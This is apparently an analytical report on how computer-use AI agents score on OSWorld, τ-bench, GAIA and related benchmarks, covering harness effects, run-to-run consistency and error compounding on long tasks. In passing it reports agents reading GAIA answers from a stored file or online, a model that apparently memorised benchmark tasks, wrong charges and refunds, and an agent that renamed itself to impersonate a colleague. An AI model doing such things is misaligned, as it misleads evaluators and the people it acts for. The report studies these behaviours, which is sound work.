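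Other models benefited less from OpenClaw. On tasks with no stored procedure, five of the eight models did worse with it than with screen control alone, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which fell from 45.6% to 33.8%. Two small InternVL models couldn't produce commands in the format OpenClaw requires and scored zero on everything. Across all tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 58% and 61% in every setup, so a harness that nearly doubles one model's score can leave another's almost unchanged.

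The effect can be just as large on OSWorld. In XLANG Lab's July 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 completed at most 23.0% of tasks by itself and 56.0% inside a system called Agent S2.5. The effect matters most for records set by systems that combine several parts. In the series of single models, the best measured effect of a better harness is only the 4.8 points that Anthropic's revision added to Opus 4.7's score.

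An employer can reasonably count gains from the harness as progress, since it would deploy the model and the harness together. But stored procedures only help with software that someone has written them for. A company whose staff use an in-house program would start from the last column of the table, where even the best setup for Opus 4.6 completed fewer than half the tasks.

### Performance on new tasks

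New tasks offer the best check on whether agents' skill extends beyond OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro*, from a team at Nvidia, has 305 of them. They run on Linux with OSWorld's standard harness but need an average of 3.45 programs each, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Some use unfamiliar versions of Linux. Each task has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal.

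| Model | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, best open-weight model | 55.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 16.7% |

Opus 5's drop from 83.4% on OSWorld is surprisingly small, given that the tasks are new and involve more programs. But the scoring is too rough to separate the three Opus models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that judges the subgoals, agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of them, close to the 95.6% for human reviewers. With nine subgoals per task, that is about one wrong judgement for every two tasks, and a single wrong judgement can turn a pass into a failure or the reverse.

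Weaker models lost far more. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but only 28.9% here, and 10.1% on the tasks with unfamiliar versions of Linux or its desktop. Dong suggests that training data come mostly from the standard Ubuntu desktop, which OSWorld also uses. Much of M3's OSWorld performance didn't carry over to other settings, whether it had memorised the tasks or been trained on very similar ones. Its clicks often missed the intended button, and only 39% of them brought it closer to a subgoal.

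Newer models operate the screen better. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of clicks that made progress rose from 86% to 93%, and the share of drags and pointer movements that did so rose from 41% to 74%. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed more than three times as many tasks as Qwen 3.5 122B, a model of about the same size from an earlier generation.

For the leading models, most of the rise on OSWorld looks like real improvement. Of the 45 points between Sonnet 4 in July 2025 and Fable 5 in August 2026, repairs to the test could account for up to 10 and a better harness for about 5, which leaves around 30. Scores of 76–78% on new tasks make it unlikely that memorisation explains much of the remainder. Epoch AI also wrote, when the record was still below 70%, that much of the progress reflected better computer use. A high OSWorld score from a less well-tested model deserves more suspicion,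 at least until someone has tried that model on tasks it hasn't seen. Once scores pass about 90%, further gains may depend as much on repairs to the test as on the agents.

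## Does an agent that completes a task once complete it every time?

An average OSWorld score doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by running agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks. Agent S3 with OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It never completed about 22% of tasks, and completed about 42% in some runs but not others. MacAgentBench's tests showed a gap too, with one agent completing 85.2% of tasks at least once in four runs and 58.6% in all four.

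### Failures cluster in certain tasks

Agents still repeat their successes far more often than they would if every task were equally hard. The table gives results from three runs per task, and the last column shows how often an agent would succeed in all three if it had the same chance on every task.

| Agent | Average success | All three runs | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
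| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 32.9% | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 1.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 1.2% |

If Sonnet 4.6 had the same 70.2% chance of completing every task, it would complete a given task three times in a row 34.6% of the time (0.702³). It actually did so on 61.2% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated on certain tasks. The published figures of 70.2% and 61.2% imply that it failed all three times on between 12% and 25% of tasks and had mixed results on between 14% and 27%.

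A company that can tell which kinds of task Sonnet completes every time could give it those, keep the rest for its staff, and have a failure rate far below the 30% average.

Three successes in a trial are weak evidence that an agent will complete a task every time, though. GPT-5 completed 45.4% of tasks three times out of three and about 36% ten times out of ten. If those two sets of runs are comparable, about one in five of the tasks that pass a three-run trial would fail at least once in seven more runs. The trial also repeats exactly the same task, whereas the details of real tasks change, such as the receipts in a monthly expense claim.

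Newer agents should do better than the ones in the table. Claude Fable 5 averages 86%, so the share of tasks it would complete three times out of three lies between 64%, if all tasks are equally hard for it, and 86%, if it always fails on the same ones.

### Looking for causes

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspected that inconsistency came from chance events in the model or the computer, unclear instructions, and agents choosing a different plan each time. They changed one factor at a time and compared the results task by task.

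The comparison by task matters because pass^k, the measure from *τ-bench*, is an average. Suppose one remedy makes 20 more tasks succeed every time and harms none, while another helps 110 and harms 90. Both raise pass^k by the same amount. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, separates them. With b tasks gained and c tasks lost, it computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance. The first remedy scores 20 and the second scores 2. The researchers added a second test, Wilcoxon's, to catch smaller changes, such as a task that goes from one success in three to two.

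### Random choices by the model

A language model normally picks each word or word fragment at random, favoring the likelier ones, so the same screenshot can lead to different clicks. The researchers removed this randomness in three small open models by always taking the likeliest fragment. They also kept other requests on the same server from affecting the model's calculations. In another test, the model wrote a plan once and received the same plan on every run.

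| Completed in all three runs | Normal | No lottery | No lottery, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |

Turning off random sampling helped two models and hurt the third by about the same amount, but it made none of them repeatable. Qwen, for instance, completed 29.3% of tasks on average without random sampling, but only 16.6% in all three runs. A model without random sampling should respond identically to identical screens, so the remaining variation presumably came from the computer, such as a page loading a moment later. One slightly different screenshot can change a click, which then changes every later screenshot.

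### Appearance, instructions and feedback

The other experiments used three stronger agents. The table shows the share of tasks that each completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Desktop looks different between runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
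| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions, plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clearer instructions, plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

To test sensitivity to appearance, the researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone. Only Sonnet's loss of 5.5 points was statistically significant. The researchers call all five changes cosmetic, but the time zone may not be. Moving the clock from Los Angeles to Tokyo changes the date for most of the day, which could affect any task that involves dates.

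Clearer instructions helped more. GPT-5 read each task's scoring script and rewrote the instruction to mention whatever the script checked. People then corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites, because 20 made the task impossible and five revealed too much. One original instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using Google Scholar. The rewrite gave the address of his profile, named the six columns and specified which paper to list, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

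But some of the gain came from working around broken tests. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but its scoring script accepted only a document with exactly three entries, so the rewritten instruction asked for three. An employer wouldn't get this kind of improvement, because the original instruction was clear and the scoring was wrong.

The largest gains in the table came from telling an agent what it had done wrong, and they have the same problem. A language model played the user and could see what the scoring script checked for. In some cases it settled a real ambiguity. For example, when an agent asked to add a "note" to a slide attached a comment, the simulated user explained that it wanted speaker notes. In another case, Sonnet turned off "Dim screen when inactive", exactly as the user had asked, but the script checked a different setting.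 The simulated user then supplied that setting's technical name and the required value. Few real users could do that, and an agent that waits for a person to diagnose its mistakes isn't working unattended.

When Sonnet got up to five more tries at each failed task without an explanation, its average success rose only from 70.2% to 73.2%. If its failures had been bad luck, with the same chance of success on every try, nearly all of them would have disappeared. Sonnet evidently kept misunderstanding the same tasks or lacked the skill to do them. Kimi's average rose from 50.8% to 62.3%, so luck probably explains a larger share of its failures.

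In the last experiment, a language model compared an agent's successful and failed runs and wrote a plan for its next attempts at the same task. GPT-5 improved with the plan and again after the plan was revised. Sonnet got worse at first, then recovered most of the loss. The researchers suspect this happened because Sonnet tends to use code, while the model writing the plan judged runs largely from changes on the screen, where the effects of code often don't appear. A company with recurring jobs could try this method, but it would need a dependable way to tell which past runs had succeeded, for which the researchers used the benchmark's scores.

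### Does consistency keep pace with success?

On OSWorld, the agents that succeed more often are also more likely to repeat their successes. Dividing the share of tasks an agent completes on all three runs by its average success rate gives the chance that a task completed on one run is also completed on the other two. This chance is 87% for Sonnet 4.6, 79% for GPT-5, 70% for Kimi and between 55% and 68% for the three small models. But these agents differ in size and harness, so the figures don't show a trend over time.

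Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked for such a trend in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and changes bookings through a fixed set of commands. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, run code and read files. A script checks only the final answer. Neither benchmark involves clicking around a desktop, so the results are evidence about agents that use software through commands, and only indirect evidence about agents that read screens.

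| Property | How the researchers tested it | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task | Agreement between runs in outcome, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, changed data formats, injected tool failures | Success rate as a share of the normal rate |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each run | How well its confidence matched the result |
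| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in the logs | How often violations occurred and how serious they were |

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the overall reliability score averages the first three. For outcome consistency, a task on which the agent succeeds in a fraction p of runs scores

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers independently reported the mistake.

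Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while average success rose steadily. They found moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Their conclusion needs qualifying for consistency, because an agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1, the same as an agent that succeeds in all five. An agent that nearly always fails therefore gets a high consistency score, and it can become far more useful without that score changing much.

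Three results pages from the Princeton project show how large this effect is: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but the scores on these pages exactly fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. The task counts in the table are therefore based on three runs.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
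|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks completed every time | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never completed | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |

If a model completed a task on one run, the chance that it also completed it on another was 56% for Claude 3 Haiku, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 92% for GPT-5.5. The number of tasks completed every time rose from at most three to at least 18, although outcome consistency barely rose. Most of the progress came from tasks that models used to fail every time and now complete every time.

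The number of tasks with mixed results fell much less, from seven to five, and with only 26 tasks even that change could be chance. These tasks cause a deployer the most trouble, because a successful trial gives false reassurance. The Princeton team's warning therefore holds for them, but the team's consistency score understates how much more work agents can now repeat successfully.

GPT-5.5 is less consistent on GAIA than on *τ-bench*. Princeton's *Agent* page gives it an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on *τ-bench*, and an average success rate of 62.8% on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers think open-ended tasks leave more ways to go wrong. They also found that agents could read some of GAIA's answers in a stored file or look them up online, and that a missing software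 component made every spreadsheet task fail. They have fixed these faults, which could have raised or lowered earlier scores.

A newer model can also be less consistent than the one it replaces. The AI data company Toloka reported in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that GPT-5.5 completed 52% of Toloka's enterprise tasks in all five attempts, the best result among 18 models. Toloka found in *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 both on average and on repeated runs. Toloka used its own benchmark and tested the two models at different times, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

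### Wording, rule-breaking and confidence

Most models in the Princeton tests coped well with failed commands and changed data formats, but less well with reworded requests. When the researchers rephrased tasks without changing their meaning, the four most accurate agents on the tracker lost between 10% and 16% of their successes, averaged over both benchmarks. The newest models handle rewording only modestly better than earlier ones.

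Safety improved much more. On *τ-bench*, Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of runs without breaking a rule, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations.

Rabanser and colleagues also report that newer models' stated confidence matches their success rates better. On *τ-bench*, the average mismatch fell from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. It fell because success rates rose, while stated confidence hardly changed. The team found overconfidence across this benchmark, and if these three models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was about 88%, 88% and 91%.

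Discrimination is the chance that a successful run had a higher confidence score than a failed one, and guessing would give 50%. On *τ-bench*, it rose from 41% for Claude 3 Haiku to 57% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, Princeton's *Key Findings* and the paper report no such improvement, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that checked only the runs with low confidence scores would therefore still miss many failures.

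## How do small error rates combine over many steps?

An agent has more chances to fail on a task with many steps, so forecasters need a way to estimate completion rates on long tasks from error rates on short ones. The simplest method is to multiply the success rates of the steps, assuming that each step has the same small chance of ruining the result. Real agents violate every assumption behind this method, and its forecasts can be far too low or far too high.

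### The multiplication rule

Let e be the chance that an agent makes a fatal error on any one step, meaning an error that leaves the task failed. If the steps are independent, the agent survives one step with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and n steps with probability

(1 − e)^n

| Fatal errors per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
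| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 73% |
| 0.033% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about three in four tasks of 30 steps but only one in 25 tasks of 318 steps. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* was longer still, and the agent submitted it at step 492. To complete 90% of 318-step tasks, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.97% per step, or one fatal error in 3,000 steps.

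Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the rule around to find the longest task that an agent completes with a given success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

By the researchers' formula, an agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. For the same chance of success, the task could be 138 steps long at 99.5% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. A gain of half a percentage point looks trivial on a test of short tasks, so the researchers argue that such tests can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

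### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit, because one agent may pack into a single step what another does in five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured length as METR does, by the time a person needs for the task. Suppose the agent has a small, constant chance λ of a fatal error in each minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

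exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln(2) / λ

Statisticians call λ a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given that nothing has gone wrong yet. The agent completes half of all tasks of length h and a quarter of tasks twice as long, so h is both a half-life and the agent's 50% time horizon. If the hazard is constant, an agent halfway through a two-hour task is as likely to finish as one starting a one-hour task.

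Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to a required success rate s gives t/h = ln(s) / ln(0.5), which fixes the ratios between horizons.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 seconds |

If all these horizons double at the same pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That lag is three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, or two years if a doubling takes four months.

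### Errors that the agent repairs

Agents sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. If an agent makes errors on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, a share e × (1 − r) of its steps contain a fatal error. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps would complete 4% of 318-step tasks without repairs and 73% if it repaired 90% of its errors. Completing 90% would require repairing about 97%.

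The multiplication rule is therefore too pessimistic if e counts every error, including those the agent repairs. This bias disappears if the forecaster estimates e from completion rates on short tasks, because repaired errors don't lower those rates. Long tasks could still differ from short ones, because they give the agent more time to notice an error but also more time for the error to affect later work.

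Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied the logs of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. A language model read each log and recorded where the damaging error entered and what happened to it. In 68 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

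These figures can't be used to estimate r, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs. A run in which the agent fully repaired its only error would probably have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample.

An error can also remain in a file or database after it is gone from the agent's history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from copies, and scored up to three entries that had been missing or wrong when the run was frozen. A note that named the error and gave the right value raised the share of correct entries to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history to show that the agent had entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The wrong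 entry was usually among those scored, and a model whose history shows a correct entry has little reason to revisit it. Software that tidies an agent's history can therefore hinder repair.

Majority voting can also correct errors. If three independent attempts at a step each go wrong 1% of the time, two or more of them go wrong only 0.03% of the time. Taking the majority answer would raise the completion rate over 318 steps from 4% to 91%. But this works only if the attempts don't make the same mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped the model Gemma3 12B with simple additions.

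### Tasks of different difficulty

The multiplication rule also assumes that every task has the same error rate. Suppose half the tasks have a fatal error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, an average of 1%. Over 100 steps, the agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Putting the 1% average into the rule gives 37%. Over 318 steps, the gap widens: the agent completes 36% of tasks overall, but the rule gives 4%, because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

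The bias reverses when a forecaster uses the 50% horizon to estimate the horizon at a higher success rate. In this mixture, the 50% horizon is about 115 steps. Assuming a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of 37 steps, but the actual 80% horizon is about 25 because the hard tasks start failing almost immediately.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works. The average error rate is 1% at the first step. After 100 steps, 86% of the runs that have not yet failed are on easy tasks, and the average error rate across all surviving runs is 0.35%, even though the rate has not fallen on any individual task.

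Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examined a dispute that turns on this effect. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's results with a formula that lets the hazard change during a task:

exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard falls during a task. Zhao proved that such a curve can't support that conclusion, because tasks with constant or even rising hazards produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty. Ord had mentioned this problem in a 2025 footnote.

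### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had made an error in more than half its runs.

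To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which the researchers attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they named self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

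Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results, partly because the checking introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting older turns helped, but only because this task requires just the latest total. An agent filing an expense claim would still need the policy it read at the start.

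Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error in 9,800 additions by the multiplication rule. Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432 numbers at the same accuracy threshold, or about one error in 1,900 additions.

Later studies suggest that reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models shown a failed attempt at a problem tend to make structurally similar errors, even when the prompt labels the attempt as wrong. The effect is smaller in frontier models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports performance drops of 10–42% after one earlier mistake and 24–62% after five. Both studies used questions and puzzles, not software. Sinha and colleagues looked at more realistic agent tasks. They read notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on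 GAIA, 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on a simulated household resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know what else to try.

Self-conditioning matters less for completion rates than these results might suggest. If the first error already makes the task fail, later errors don't change the outcome. The same is true of errors that only carry an earlier one forward, which were the largest category of failure in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses. Self-conditioning lowers the completion rate when the first error was minor or when the agent could otherwise have repaired it.

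The rule fails more directly when the chance of a *first* fatal error rises during a run. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured first errors by Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. Its chance of a first mistake with repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Errors in processing each record stayed roughly level, and the numbering never failed in 8,000 steps. Part of the rise came from the task getting harder, because codes from 150 or 300 records back could reappear only late in the run.

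Serval also changed the record number in the model's history by 10. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs, but when a reminder of the true count preceded each message, it returned to the right number within two steps. An agent may therefore be able to repair an error easily once it receives the correct value from an outside source.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the number of steps. Even slow growth can make a forecast badly wrong. If the fatal error rate is 0.1% plus 0.005 percentage points for every step so far, the agent completes 95% of 30-step tasks. The multiplication rule would then predict 57% success on 318-step tasks, but the actual success rate would be 6%.

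### Failures that belong to no single step

Some failures come from a wrong plan or a forgotten constraint, even though every later step may be reasonable given that mistake. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the instructions passed to the agents, or the rule for when to stop, so going back to a saved point would only have repeated the fault.

They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A tester could call the renaming the fatal step, but the agent also failed to reconsider on each of those 81 turns.

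In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) found failures that clustered at particular points. They had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 checksum, a long string of digits and letters derived from a text, through 196 tool calls. The model had to copy four large numbers correctly from call to call. At 99% accuracy per call, the multiplication rule predicts a 14% success rate. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were correct. But another 71 runs produced no answer, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted.

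Seven of the longer runs also skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the calculation's 64 rounds, which no successful run did. Independent errors wouldn't keep occurring in the same rounds.

A simple way to include such failures is to give each task a chance c of failing for reasons unrelated to its length:

(1 − c) × (1 − e)^n

If c is 20% and e is 0.1%, the agent completes 78% of 30-step tasks and 58% of 318-step tasks. A forecaster who attributed all the 30-step failures to errors on individual steps would predict that the agent completes only 7% of the 318-step tasks. The same forecaster would be too optimistic about very short tasks, because the completion rate never exceeds 80%, however short the task. c probably grows with length, because longer tasks tend to have more constraints to forget.

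### Data that would tell these explanations apart

Completion rates at different task lengths aren't enough to tell these effects apart, because several of them can change the curve's shape in the same way.

| Departure from the rule | Error in a forecast for long tasks | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs errors | Too pessimistic, if e counts every slip | Logs of successful and failed runs, with each error and repair marked |
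| Tasks differ in difficulty | Too pessimistic, if e is an average over tasks | Repeated runs of each task |
| The error rate rises during a task | Too optimistic | The same task at several lengths |
| Errors cause further errors | Too optimistic, if the first error wasn't fatal | Copies of one run, with and without a planted error |
| The plan is wrong from the start | Too pessimistic, if the risk doesn't grow with length | Causes of failure on short and long versions of a task |

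Zhao used METR's existing repeated runs to look for changes in the hazard. If each task has a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task from the same mix of difficulties, because both require two hours of work without a failure. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, succeeding twice on a 100-step task and succeeding once on a 200-step task both have a 42% chance. If the hazard rises during a task, one long run is less likely to succeed than two short runs are to both succeed, and if the hazard falls, it is more likely.

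Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models in METR's older data release, even after Zhao excluded pairs of runs from the same batch. A shared technical fault might have made both runs in such a pair fail. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where three of the five leading models with suitable pairs of runs showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs but kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising hazard.

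Even a clear result would not show whether agents get worse as they work or whether longer tasks are harder per minute, because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on longer and longer portions of one task, and planting errors in some runs to see whether the agent recovers. An expense claim would suit this test because a tester could stop the agent after it reads the policy, matches the receipts or submits the form.

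## What happens to completion rates when the work gets longer?

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld's short tasks but at most 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The multiplication rule assumes the same small risk of a fatal error at every step. Its forecasts of the completion rate for these workflows range from 54% to 0.02%, depending on how the forecaster measures length. The workflows also differ from the older tasks in kind, so the drop doesn't show the effect of length alone.

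### Office workflows that take an hour or more

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released the 108 workflows in June 2026. A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of them, after learning the software from tutorials and manuals. The agent works on a Linux desktop with access to 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Workflows involve 2.44 programs or websites on average, compared with 1.35 in OSWorld. In ten workflows, messages arrive partway through and change the task. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask a simulated user about it.

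Two people completed each workflow to check that it was possible. Scoring programs check most of the final state. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assesses things like whether an email suits its context, and its verdicts make up 11.5% of the total score. In a trial on 20 tasks, its verdicts matched people's on 98.5% of checkpoints.

The table gives results with a limit of 500 steps. In batched mode, a model can send several commands, or tool calls, in one step. In single mode, it sends one and then looks at the screen again.

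| Model | Mode | Completion rate | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 |
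| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 |

The best completion rate comes from about 22 successes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 29%. The difference between Opus 4.8's two modes is about two workflows and could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of workflows whether the step limit was 150, 300 or 500. Opus 4.8 completed a larger share but was much more expensive, costing about $72 per attempt in batched mode, or about $350 per completed workflow.

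The scores may understate what the agents can do. The benchmark's developers had GPT-5.5 label reports on each run, and people then checked the labels. 43% of GPT-5.5's runs and 40% of Opus 4.7's were labelled as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or the scoring program registered. The label also covers problems such as expired website sessions, and a mismatch didn't necessarily determine the result. In one run, Opus 4.7 was filling in a visa application when it noticed that a bank certificate showed only $12,000 for a programme that cost $18,000. It asked for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application, but lost points because of how the scoring program handled equivalent answers. If many tasks have such faults, the highest possible score is well below 100%.

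### Completion by length of task

Two annotators independently estimated how long a skilled person would need for each workflow, giving a range such as 10–30 minutes. The developers combined the midpoints and sorted the workflows into five groups. Their breakdown covers four models, but not Opus 4.8.

| Human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
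| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest workflows. For a single model, this is fairly weak evidence of a completion rate near zero, because an agent with a 16% chance of completing each workflow would fail all 17 about one time in twenty. Four models failing all of them is stronger evidence, although their results aren't independent because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

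For workflows of up to about two and a quarter hours, completion rates fell more slowly than they would if the risk of failure per minute were constant. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the workflows that take under 45 minutes. Workflows in the 90–137 minute group are at least twice as long, so with a constant risk it should have completed at most 5.8% (0.24²) of them. That would be one or two of the 24 workflows in the group, but it completed four. The most likely reason is that workflows of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

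The first row of the table matters more for a deployer than the last. Even on workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, the best of these models failed three times out of four. The agents often struggled with work that people find easy. Of the workflows that take a person under half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 0.3 across five models, and only 11% had one above 0.7. Two of those five models were weak, which lowers the averages, but GPT-5.5's 24% shows that strong models also struggled.

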